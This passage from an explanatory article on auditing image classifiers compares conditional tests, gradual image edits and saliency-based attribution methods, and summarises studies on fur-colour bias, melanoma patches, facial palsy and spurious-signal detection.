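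This experiment is a good argument against using the raw association, but it doesn't test conditioning on the annotation. If colour is unrelated to the bar's position and width within each class, comparing red and green bars of the same orientation should give about the same result as switching colours. That comparison would be much noisier in the last dataset, where only one bar in a hundred has the unusual colour for its class.

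Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern when they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. When the object was in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its causal effect was 0.13 and the difference of means was 0.23. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When two types of room were easy to tell apart, the networks learned not to use the object.

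Nobody can redraw an ordinary photograph with one feature changed, so Goyal and colleagues also trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, then rebuilds an image from the code and a chosen class and feature value. Their first method generates a pair of new images from the same code, with different values of the feature. Their second encodes a real image and rebuilds it with the feature switched. For the bars in the last row of the table, the first method estimated an effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58, but the second estimated 0.30. In the second row, the second method estimated 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed nearly the whole effect.

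An autoencoder can also learn the correlations in its training images, for example by adding a car when someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the estimated effects. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the output, and changing a randomly assigned dummy feature should have almost none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the dummy feature had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they could still be wrong if both checks pass.

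*CEBaB* (2022) tests explanation methods for language models using pairs of texts that differ in one concept. Researchers can compare the actual change in a model's output with the change that an explanation method predicts. Most of the methods it evaluated did not beat a simple baseline.

### Following the output through a gradual edit

Comparing only two versions of an image can miss an effect. Suppose someone gradually edits a young person's brown hair to grey and then to white. An age classifier may give an older age for grey hair but return to a younger one for white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. This example comes from *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, in which Penzel and Denzler propose a score called the expected property gradient magnitude:

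E[|∇ₓŶ|] ≈ (1/N) Σₓ |∇ₓŶ(Iₓ)|.

Here Iₓ is the image edited to have feature value x, and N is the number of edited versions. The gradient at each version is half the difference between the outputs for the next and previous versions. At either end, it is the difference between the outputs for that version and its only neighbour.

Suppose five versions of the photograph give scores for "old" of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The gradients are 0.20, 0.20, 0, −0.20 and −0.20. Their average is zero, and so is the difference between the first and last scores, but their average magnitude is 0.16.

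With only two versions, the score is the absolute difference between the classifier's outputs for them. It can detect effects that cancel out in the causal concept effect. For example, darkening a lesion raises the contrast network's output by 0.2 on light skin and lowers it by 0.2 on dark skin. If both kinds of skin are equally common, the causal concept effect is 0, but the average absolute difference is 0.2.

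The score doesn't show the direction of the change, and random fluctuations also increase it. Penzel and Denzler therefore add a shuffle test. They randomly reassign the outputs to the edited versions 10,000 times, recompute the score each time and check whether the real score is unusual compared with the shuffled scores, at a significance level of 0.01. The test is two-sided because shuffling a smooth response usually makes the output jump around, so a smooth response can have an unusually low score.

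So a significant result means that the output changes systematically as the edit progresses, but the change may be tiny. In another of their experiments, one network never learned its task and had 50% accuracy on two balanced classes. Its average score for the edited feature was 0.00001, but the test was significant at 19 of the 101 points in training where they applied it. The size of the score and any change in the predicted class are more informative than the p-value.

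### Fur colour and background in three networks

Penzel and Denzler applied this method to their three cat-and-dog networks, two of which were trained on data that linked fur colour to species. They used an image-editing model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black", and has a setting for how strongly it follows them. By raising this setting in small steps, they made 92 versions of one photograph of a light-furred dog.

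They also edited photographs of ten light dogs and ten dark cats, using ordinary image processing to darken or brighten the background, with stronger changes closer to the edge. The table gives the expected property gradient magnitude for each network.

| Edit | Images | Unbiased | Dark cats | Dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur colour | One light dog | 0.0099 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 |
| Fur colour | Ten light dogs | 0.00598 | 0.00863 | 0.00888 |
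| Fur colour | Ten dark cats | 0.00638 | 0.01207 | 0.01084 |
| Background | One light dog | 0.00060 | 0.00006 | 0.00013 |
| Background | Ten light dogs | 0.00289 | 0.00015 | 0.00193 |
| Background | Ten dark cats | 0.00080 | 0.00004 | 0.00188 |

Every result was significant. The fur edits made both biased networks change their predictions, on the single photograph and on average over each set of ten. The unbiased network kept its original prediction in all three cases. On average, the background edits did not change any network's prediction.

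For the single dog, the two networks' scores for fur colour are similar, although their behaviour differs much more. Over 92 versions, the biased network's 0.0109 adds up to a total movement of about 1.0, the same as one move from a confident answer to the opposite one. The unbiased network's 0.0099 adds up to about 0.9, although its score for "cat" never passed 0.5. Its output must have moved both up and down, which the score doesn't show because it measures only the size of the changes. It is therefore worth including a plot of the output against the strength of the edit with the score.

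The difference between the networks is clearer over all the test images, where editing the fur gave scores of 0.0009 to 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0025 to 0.0047 for the biased ones. For each of the four combinations of species and original fur colour, the edit had the largest effect on the network trained on that combination. For example, turning dark cats light had the most effect on the network trained on dark cats. This makes sense because the edit turns an animal that the network classifies well into one whose colour misleads it.

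### Which method to believe about the background

Both methods indicate that all three networks use fur colour, but their results for the background differ. Most of the conditional tests found that only the biased networks use the background, whereas editing one dog's background had the largest effect on the unbiased network.

The edit is better evidence on whether the unbiased network responds to the background at all. The network is deterministic, so its output can change only if the pixels change. The opposing evidence is only that two of the three tests found no dependence. Partial correlation can easily miss a small effect, or one that raises the score in some photographs and lowers it in others. The effect on the single dog is small, with a total movement of about 0.06 over the whole edit.

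The larger effect for the ten light dogs is less convincing. At strong settings, the unbiased network began to classify some of these dogs as cats, and Penzel and Denzler suspect that the edit had also changed the animals. This network's score for "cat" rises when a dog's fur gets darker, so the network may have responded to darker fur instead of a darker background. The conditional tests can also fail to separate the effect of fur from that of background.

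Neither method gives a reliable ranking of the three networks. All the photographs in the background comparison show light dogs or dark cats, the same two kinds of animal the dark-cats network was trained on. That network classifies 94% of such test images correctly, so many of its scores are probably close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in log-odds barely moves the probability. The dark-dogs network gets about half of them wrong. A fairer comparison would include dark dogs and light cats and measure changes in log-odds.

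Saturation could explain some of the dark-cats network's tiny background effects, which range from 0.00004 to 0.00015. But these effects still suggest that its positive conditional result came mainly from fur colour. For the dark-dogs network, the effects of about 0.0019 in both sets of ten give the conditional result some support. Background brightness probably affects all three networks' outputs much less than fur colour does, and the majority vote's yes-or-no result for whether a network uses the background is probably too coarse.

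### Colourful patches next to melanomas

Conditioning could test the colourful patches only among benign lesions, because the archive has no images of a patch next to a melanoma. A doctor would be more worried about that combination.

Penzel and Denzler created this combination by blending patches into ten melanoma photographs, using five patches for each and varying the opacity from fully transparent to fully opaque. They tested four network designs, each with three sets of weights. One set was trained on skin images in which half of the benign moles had patches, another on skin images without patches, and the third on ImageNet alone.

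| Network | Trained with patches | Trained without patches | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 | 0.00129 |

For ResNet18, training with patches made the effect almost nine times as large, and the network's average prediction changed from melanoma to mole. ViT-B/16 was the only one of the four networks trained with patches whose average prediction did not change.

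These results are stronger evidence about patches than the earlier conditional tests. The patient, lesion and camera stay the same, so they can't explain the change in output. The networks trained without patches serve as a control. If the patches had mattered only because they covered part of the image or looked artificial, these networks should have reacted strongly too, but they hardly did. The experiment doesn't prove that the networks in the 2021 audit used the patches, since those were different networks, but it makes that explanation more plausible.

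Edits can also show how a classifier's use of a feature changes during training. Penzel and Denzler turned a young person's hair grey in one photograph and used it after every epoch to test eight network designs being trained to tell young faces from old ones. The edit changed the prediction of a DenseNet121 that started from ImageNet weights at 86 of 101 checkpoints, compared with 5 for one trained from scratch. Both classified the original photograph correctly after every epoch, so accuracy on that photograph would not have revealed the difference. The effect rose and fell even late in training, but the test used only one face, so it's unclear how general this is.

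### Making one side of a face less expressive

Existing photographs make it hard to compare patients with facial palsy to healthy people. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner and colleagues first ran conditional tests on photographs of 36 patients and 36 healthy people, all of whom had tried to look happy. They tested 17 expression classifiers for dependence on two measures, whether the person had palsy and how similar the two halves of the face were. In 33 of the 34 pairings of classifier and measure, most of the tests found a dependence. But the researchers had photographed the two groups with different camera systems, so a response to the camera could have produced the same result.

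To remove such differences, they generated 200 artificial people with a three-dimensional face model that describes an expression as movements of points on the face. They multiplied the movements on the left side by a number s, where s = 1 gives a symmetric expression and s = 0 leaves that side still. For each person, classifier and emotion, they rendered 10 levels of symmetry at each of 90 moments as a neutral face took on the expression. Their score is the average signed change in output per step of symmetry. The shuffle test swaps outputs between levels of symmetry only within the same moment.

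All 102 scores, for 17 classifiers and six emotions, were positive. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0373, so one step towards symmetry raised the output by an average of at most 3.7 percentage points. The six classifiers trained on the FER2013 dataset recognised an average of 97% of the symmetric happy faces, 60% at s = 0.5 and 14% at s = 0. They also recognised 97% of the happy expressions of the real healthy people but only 58% of the patients'.

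Büchner and colleagues conclude that symmetry and the outputs are causally linked. But lowering s also makes the whole face less expressive, since one side moves less and the other doesn't make up for it. A classifier that measured only the total amount of smiling would give lower scores too. The rendered faces already include a full expression on one side only and a half-strength expression on both sides, which have the same total movement. If the one-sided face scored lower, that would be much better evidence that symmetry affects the outputs.

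Artificial faces may also affect classifiers differently from photographs. One version of the classifier HSEmotion recognised every symmetric artificial happy face but none of the real happy expressions, from patients or healthy people. Büchner and colleagues had adjusted the artificial expressions to suit each classifier, which helps explain the perfect result. They acknowledge that artificial faces differ from real ones and that their edits leave out some forms of asymmetry in palsy, such as involuntary movements that accompany intended ones.

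### Removing a feature from every image

Another way to use edits is to give every test image the same value of a feature and see how much accuracy falls. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) does this for features that a computer can calculate from the pixels, such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

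The simplest approach would be to adjust the pixels in whatever direction changes the feature fastest. But this can produce images unlike any in the dataset. Changing an ellipse's proportions this way, for example, produces a shape that is no longer an ellipse. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, which researchers call the data manifold. To stay close to it, the method uses an autoencoder:

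1. Encode the image as a short code z.
2. Change z slightly in the direction that moves the feature f fastest towards its average value b. This direction comes from the gradient of f(φ(z)), where φ is the decoder that turns codes into images.
3. Decode the new code, recalculate the feature and repeat until it reaches b.

As a baseline, the experiments also remove random linear features, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the pixels. The table shows accuracy before and after each removal.

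| | Alzheimer's disease | Type of cell nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.821 | 0.606 |
| Random feature removed | 0.816 | 0.524 |
| Volume or size removed | 0.530 | 0.449 |
| Aspect ratio removed | 0.798 | 0.519 |
| Average brightness removed | 0.806 | not tested |
| Colour saturation removed | not tested | 0.468 |
| Hue removed | not tested | 0.482 |

The first classifier distinguishes people with Alzheimer's from healthy people using MRI scans of the hippocampus from 925 people. Its accuracy falls nearly to chance, which is 0.5, when every hippocampus has the same volume. The second sorts nuclei into six types, with a chance accuracy of about 0.17. It seems to use size, saturation and hue, but the evidence is much weaker than for the Alzheimer's classifier. Removing a random feature already lowers its accuracy by 8 percentage points, and removing one of these three lowers it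 by only 4 to 8 points more.

The result for volume also depends heavily on how the edit is made. When the researchers changed volume directly in the pixels, without the autoencoder, accuracy fell only to 0.772. Editing along the data manifold produces more realistic images, but it may also change the shape and texture that usually accompany a small hippocampus. The manifold edit therefore gives good evidence that the classifier uses volume or something closely tied to it, but can't fully establish which.

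On artificial ellipses, whose class depends only on aspect ratio, removing that feature reduced accuracy from 0.872 to 0.494, about chance. The causal concept effect was correctly largest for aspect ratio, at 0.916, but it was also 0.315 for size. The paper suggests that the conditional autoencoder used to measure this effect didn't control the features precisely enough.

### When an edit changes more than the feature

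Some failed edits are easy to see. When Penzel and Denzler told the editing model to change the background but keep the fur unchanged, it altered one animal more than the background and replaced another altogether. They therefore switched to ordinary image processing for the sets of ten. Strong hair edits also added unwanted artefacts. They sensibly recommend inspecting the edited images, but a network may respond to changes that people can't see.

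More training data doesn't necessarily solve this, because the hierarchy theorem also applies to image generators. A generator trained on ordinary photographs may reproduce them perfectly and still not learn what should happen when one feature changes. For example, if dark fur usually appears in dim photographs, the generator may darken the room along with the fur.

Sometimes an auditor can avoid artificial images by changing the real object. Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as they turned on a turntable. They then measured how closely CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each photograph with the correct animal. The match was best from the side and worst from the front or back. This is convincing evidence that a toy's orientation affects the model's output, because the photographs of each toy show the same object. An auditor can't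 change the symmetry of a patient's melanoma in this way.

Symmetry can also be changed in more than one way, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a lesion covers 10 mm² to the left of its midline and 14 mm² to the right. Mirroring either half makes the lesion perfectly symmetric about that line, but mirroring the left half reduces its total area from 24 to 20 mm², while mirroring the right half increases it to 28 mm². If a network scores larger lesions higher and ignores symmetry, the first edit will lower the score and the second will raise it, so an auditor who tried only one would wrongly conclude that symmetry matters. If both edits move the score in the same direction, a simple response to area can't explain the result, though the network could still be responding to the border or to an unnatural seam down the middle.

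## How the method compares with saliency maps and other attribution methods

Attribution methods divide the classifier's score for one image among its pixels or regions, and a saliency map shows the result as a picture. These methods don't require an auditor to name a feature or produce a convincing new image, as editing a lesion's symmetry does.

### How attribution methods compute their results

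The simplest saliency map shows the gradient ∂Ŷ/∂Iᵥ, the rate at which the score changes with the value Iᵥ of pixel v. SmoothGrad averages these maps over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero while propagating gradients back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, so its maps show coarse regions instead of single pixels.

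A gradient can be zero because the score has levelled off, even if the pixel matters. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline image B, often plain black, and averages the gradient along the path from B to the actual image I:

(Iᵥ − Bᵥ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Ŷ(B + α(I − B))/∂Iᵥ dα.

Propagation methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass shares of the output back, layer by layer, to the pixels.

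Occlusion, LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, usually with grey, and records how much the score changes. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. SHAP approximates each patch's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the patch's average contribution to the score over all possible orders of revealing the patches.

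These methods can give different results even for a very simple network. Suppose the score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the darkness of two spots on a lesion. Both spots are fully dark (a = b = 1), and the baseline is a lesion without spots.

| Method | Result for each spot |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Occlusion, one spot at a time | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 |
| LIME, weighting all four combinations equally | 0.5 |
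| SHAP | 0.5 |

Hiding one spot doesn't change the score, because the other spot alone is enough for the maximum. With SHAP, whichever spot is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets an average of 0.5. Both results are correct for what the methods measure, but an auditor who saw only the occlusion map would think the network ignored the spots.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts with a named concept, such as stripes. The auditor collects images with and without stripes and fits a linear classifier to separate them using the activations in one of the network's layers. The direction from "without" to "with" represents the concept. TCAV then calculates the share of images in a class whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

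### Five differences from conditioning

| | Gradients and propagation | Occlusion, LIME and most SHAP methods | TCAV | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One input | One input | All images of a class | The whole evaluation set |
| What the result is about | Pixels or regions | Regions | A named concept | A named property |
| Access to internals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What the auditor must supply | Nothing beyond the image | Nothing beyond the image | A concept and example images | A measured feature and annotations |
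| Main risk of confounding | A region has many properties | A region has many properties, and hiding it creates unnatural images | The example images differ in other ways too | Other features vary with X within an annotation |

Auditors sometimes average saliency maps to describe a whole population. This works only if the same place in each picture shows the same thing, as in brain scans that researchers have aligned to a template. Averaging makes little sense for photographs of dogs in different poses.

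In their 2019 paper, Reimers and colleagues argue that saliency methods don't handle confounding, which is only partly right. Gradients and occlusion measure how the network responds to its input, so a correlation between colour and label in the test images can't create an effect by itself. But confounding can still make the map hard to interpret. If the map marks a red circle, a reader can't tell from it whether the network used the circle's colour or its shape.

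For example, Penzel and Denzler applied six attribution methods to the cat-and-dog networks with a photograph of a dog as input, and the head was often the most important region. They point out that the maps of the original photograph don't show whether the head's shape, the ears or the fur colour mattered. When they darkened the fur, the colours in the LIME and SHAP maps flipped. This made fur colour a much more likely explanation, though the edit was needed to single it out.

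### Whether a map can show symmetry, position or spread

Reimers and colleagues object that a saliency map can't show a variance. The same objection would apply to a lesion's symmetry or position. It holds for the usual saliency image, but the gradients used to compute that image contain more information.

Suppose a change t, such as a small shift to the right, alters every pixel smoothly. By the chain rule, the score then changes at the rate

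dŶ/dt = Σᵥ (∂Ŷ/∂Iᵥ) × (dIᵥ/dt).

The gradient determines how the classifier responds to any sufficiently small change in the input, including a change in position or symmetry. But the auditor has to specify the change, just as they have to name the feature when conditioning.

A lesion covers L = 10 mm² to the left of a midline and R = 14 mm² to the right. One network's score is 0.5 + 0.01(R − L)², so it responds to asymmetry. A second network's score rises with R − L, so it responds to position. A third network's score rises with L + R, so it responds to area. The table shows how each score changes when the lesion grows slightly on one side.

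| Network responds to | Original, growth on left | Original, growth on right | Mirror image, growth on left | Mirror image, growth on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Position | Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Area | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

A map of absolute values marks both edges for all three networks, so it can't distinguish them. A signed map distinguishes the area network from the other two, and a second map, of the mirror image, distinguishes the asymmetry network from the position network. But if the lesion is perfectly symmetric, the asymmetry network's gradient is zero and its map is blank, even though the network uses only asymmetry.

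So saliency maps can address symmetry and position, but only if the auditor already suspects that the classifier uses them and compares several maps. The gradients of real networks are also much noisier than those in this example. If the auditor can measure symmetry and has annotations, a conditional-effect plot is easier to read.

The grid experiment gives similar results. Besides their conditional tests, Reimers and colleagues drew three kinds of map for the four estimators: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the change in output after replacing one cell with the mean of the others. They thought nobody could tell from these maps which features an estimator used, except for the oracle, whose maps were zero everywhere because it ignores the grid.

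They judged the maps by eye, though, and a calculation can extract more. For the estimator that returns the standard deviation S of N cells, the gradient at cell i is

(aᵢ − ā) / (N × S),

where aᵢ is the cell's value and ā is the grid's mean. A scatter plot of gradient against cell value would be a perfectly straight line. For the linear formula, the gradient at each cell is a fixed weight, the same for every grid. Two grids would therefore be enough to tell these estimators apart. The experiment shows that looking at maps can fail, not that the maps lack the information.

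### Whether the maps depend on the trained network

A convincing map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. They proposed two checks:

1. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after. They also tried randomising one layer at a time.
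2. Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

If saliency maps hardly change when the network's layers are randomized, they can't explain what the network learned. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed checks for this. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, and the maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized.

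The results for integrated gradients depended on the measure. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the values had changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the image is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel gets zero, so the map resembles the digit whatever the network has learned.

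Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task confounds the first check, because the task determines both what the network learns and what the images look like. If each image contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, and a correct map of the trained network should mark the same object. The two networks' maps would then be similar because of the images, not because the method is faulty.

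They therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the two-object task it marked the relevant object.

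This reply rebuts the general claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the network, but it is less reassuring for a skin audit. Photographs of lesions usually show one centred object, so the method might produce the same outline for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check may be too weak to rank methods, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass their version of it.

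Researchers still use the original weight randomisation check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, repeats the criticism of guided backpropagation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new image classifier, finds that its maps change considerably, and takes this as a sign that they mark what the model responds to. That conclusion is too strong, because a map that changes with the weights could still mark the wrong region.

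### Planted signals

A better test is to plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the maps expose it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

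They first edited images directly to confirm which networks relied on the signal. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal switched more than 85% of eligible predictions to the class that had it in training, and "normal" if each of the three signals switched fewer than 10% for every class. Then they measured how closely each network's maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and above 0.75 is high.

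| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Age from hand X-rays | Doesn't | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Doesn't | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag was very weak evidence of reliance. With plain gradients, the similarity was even higher for the normal network. Reliance on the blurred background was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods, and when the test images contained no tag, the maps were not a reliable warning.

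TCAV did better if the auditor already suspected the right signal. It detected the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). No method led people to clearly reject the spurious network if they hadn't been warned about spurious signals. Among those who had, the network's median rating was 2 with TCAV, 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. Participants therefore had trouble finding even a visible tag with a saliency map.

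The study didn't include conditioning, which would have had different strengths. Blur is easy to quantify, so an auditor could test it like any other feature. But if the tag always accompanied one class in the test set, the auditor would have nothing to compare.

### A network with hand-set weights

A trained network may not use the features its designers intended, even if it is perfectly accurate. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy but did not use the objects in the centre. For their main tests, they therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours. They knew exactly which pixels mattered and scored each attribution method on how well it found them.

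Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline, the default in many applications, but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. Occlusion showed the same pattern. The result for integrated gradients follows from its formula, in which Iᵥ − Bᵥ is zero for every background pixel when the baseline is the true background colour. Those pixels then can't receive any importance, whereas they can with a black baseline.

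Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero importance to black pixels, so it can miss a network's use of darkness in the darkest part of a melanoma.

LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into patches. It failed with one standard segmentation algorithm, passed with another, and did best with the more recent Segment Anything model. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

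Zhang and colleagues also examined a popular way of scoring attribution methods, which inserts pixels in order of supposed importance and tracks the network's output. When they made the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do, the correlation between this score's ranking of the methods and the true ranking dropped from 0.42 to 0.02. Rankings of attribution methods on real networks, where nobody knows the true ranking, may therefore be unreliable.

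### A contest to predict the effect of an edit

Penzel and Denzler compared attribution methods with their own property gradients, which measure how much a network's output changes during a gradual edit. In the WACV 2026 version of their paper, they tested how well each method predicts whether an edit will change the output. They edited fur colour in 150 test images of each species and added colourful patches to 100 photographs of melanomas.

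A saliency map doesn't provide such a prediction, so they derived one by drawing a map before and after the edit and taking the mean squared difference between the two. A difference above a threshold counted as a prediction of change. For every method, including their own, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

| Network | Property gradient | Best attribution method | Worst attribution method |
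|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, unbiased | 86.1% | 84.8% (DeepLIFT) | 84.7% (SHAP) |
| Cats and dogs, dark cats | 84.3% | 67.7% (occlusion) | 58.6% (LIME) |
| Cats and dogs, dark dogs | 82.2% | 67.1% (occlusion) | 56.5% (LIME) |
| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 95.5% | 80.0% (Grad-CAM) | 75.9% (SHAP) |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 94.3% | 79.0% (Grad-CAM) | 72.8% (SHAP) |
| Skin lesions, ConvNeXt-S | 92.9% | 78.0% (Grad-CAM) | 74.8% (SHAP) |
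| Skin lesions, ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 80.3% (Grad-CAM) | 75.9% (integrated gradients) |

Each figure for skin lesions is an average over a network trained with patches and one trained without them.

The comparison is strongly biased towards property gradients, because they are calculated from the outputs for the edited images, and those same outputs determine whether the prediction changed. Anyone who has the outputs can check directly, without error, whether it did. The large gap therefore mainly shows that two summaries of the same numbers agree, while a change in a saliency map is a much less direct measure.

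All six attribution methods scored between 84.67% and 84.83% on the unbiased network, probably because only about 15% of the edits changed the prediction and the best threshold amounted to predicting "no change" almost every time.

A fairer comparison would require a prediction before anyone ran the network on the edited image. Gradients could be used to make this prediction through the chain-rule formula, with the difference between the edited and original pixels as the change. The comparison didn't include conditioning and couldn't easily have done so, because conditioning gives one result for a population rather than a prediction for each image. Penzel and Denzler say they aim to complement saliency methods, not replace them.

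### Saliency maps that take a confounder into account

Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019), in *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets*, combined saliency with a statistical test. They worked with networks that diagnose disease from brain scans. If the patients are older than the healthy participants, some of the regions on the map may reflect ageing instead of the disease. Their method has two steps:

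1. For each internal feature f of the network, fit f = β₀ + β₁s + β₂z over all the training images, where s is the network's score and z is the confounder, such as age. If β₂ differs significantly from zero, mark the feature as confounded.
2. Draw the gradient map again, but block every path that runs through a confounded feature.

In brain scans of 122 people with HIV (average age 51) and 223 people without it (average age 45), the test marked 804 of the network's 4,096 features as confounded by age. Chance alone would produce about 205 at the 5% level. Blocking the marked features weakened the saliency map around the rear of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that grow with age. In a second network, which told adolescent boys from girls, controlling for stage of puberty weakened the map mainly in the frontal and inferior parietal regions.

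The cleaned map is useful for learning about HIV, but it can mislead someone auditing the network because it leaves out any reliance on the ventricles. An auditor should look at the part that the method removed.

The test also holds the network's score fixed rather than the diagnosis. In the worst case, the score is a single age-related feature, so s = f. The regression then fits perfectly with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, and the method doesn't mark that feature even though the network relies on it completely. Replacing s with the diagnosis would avoid this and give a linear version of the condition that Reimers and colleagues test, applied inside the network.

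### Using attribution to find features worth testing

Conditioning can't identify which features to test, so an auditor can look for candidates in saliency maps. If the maps often highlight dogs' heads, the auditor can measure fur colour, ear shape and head size, and test each one separately among dogs and among cats. A false alarm from a map only adds a test, but features in a region the maps miss may go untested. The auditor should choose features on one set of images and test them on another, because a pattern that appeared by chance in the first set would look significant if tested on the same images.

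Automatic concept discovery can also provide hints, though they may be obscure. Penzel and Denzler used one method to find the internal concepts that contributed most to each network's "cat" score, and another to describe those concepts in words. For the unbiased network, the top concept was "cats". For the network trained on dark cats, it was "vehicles", and the words closest to the second concept included "black" and "armor". For the network trained on dark dogs, the words for the second concept included "white". Someone who already suspected fur colour would see the pattern, but "vehicles" would have misled most auditors.

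### Where attribution works better

Attribution methods can help explain a single prediction. If a doctor wants to know why one patient's mole scored 0.83, a result about the average melanoma isn't much use, and the patient may not yet have a diagnosis to use as the reference annotation. An occlusion map needs no annotation and may show that the score comes from a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

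If every melanoma in an archive has a skin marking and no benign lesion does, conditioning on the annotated diagnosis leaves no way to compare marked and unmarked lesions. Covering the marking in one photograph might still reveal whether the network uses it, provided the network doesn't react to the cover itself. Errors in the annotation can't produce a false result in this test, because the calculation doesn't use the annotation.

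Attribution can find features that a conditional test misses when the classifier is very accurate. In the two-coin example, a classifier that correctly computes "A or B" shows no dependence on either coin once the annotation is fixed. But if A is tails and B is heads, setting B to tails changes the output from 1 to 0, so a single input is enough to show that the classifier uses B. If both coins are heads, changing either one alone doesn't change the output, as with the two dark spots, so the auditor should try more than one input.
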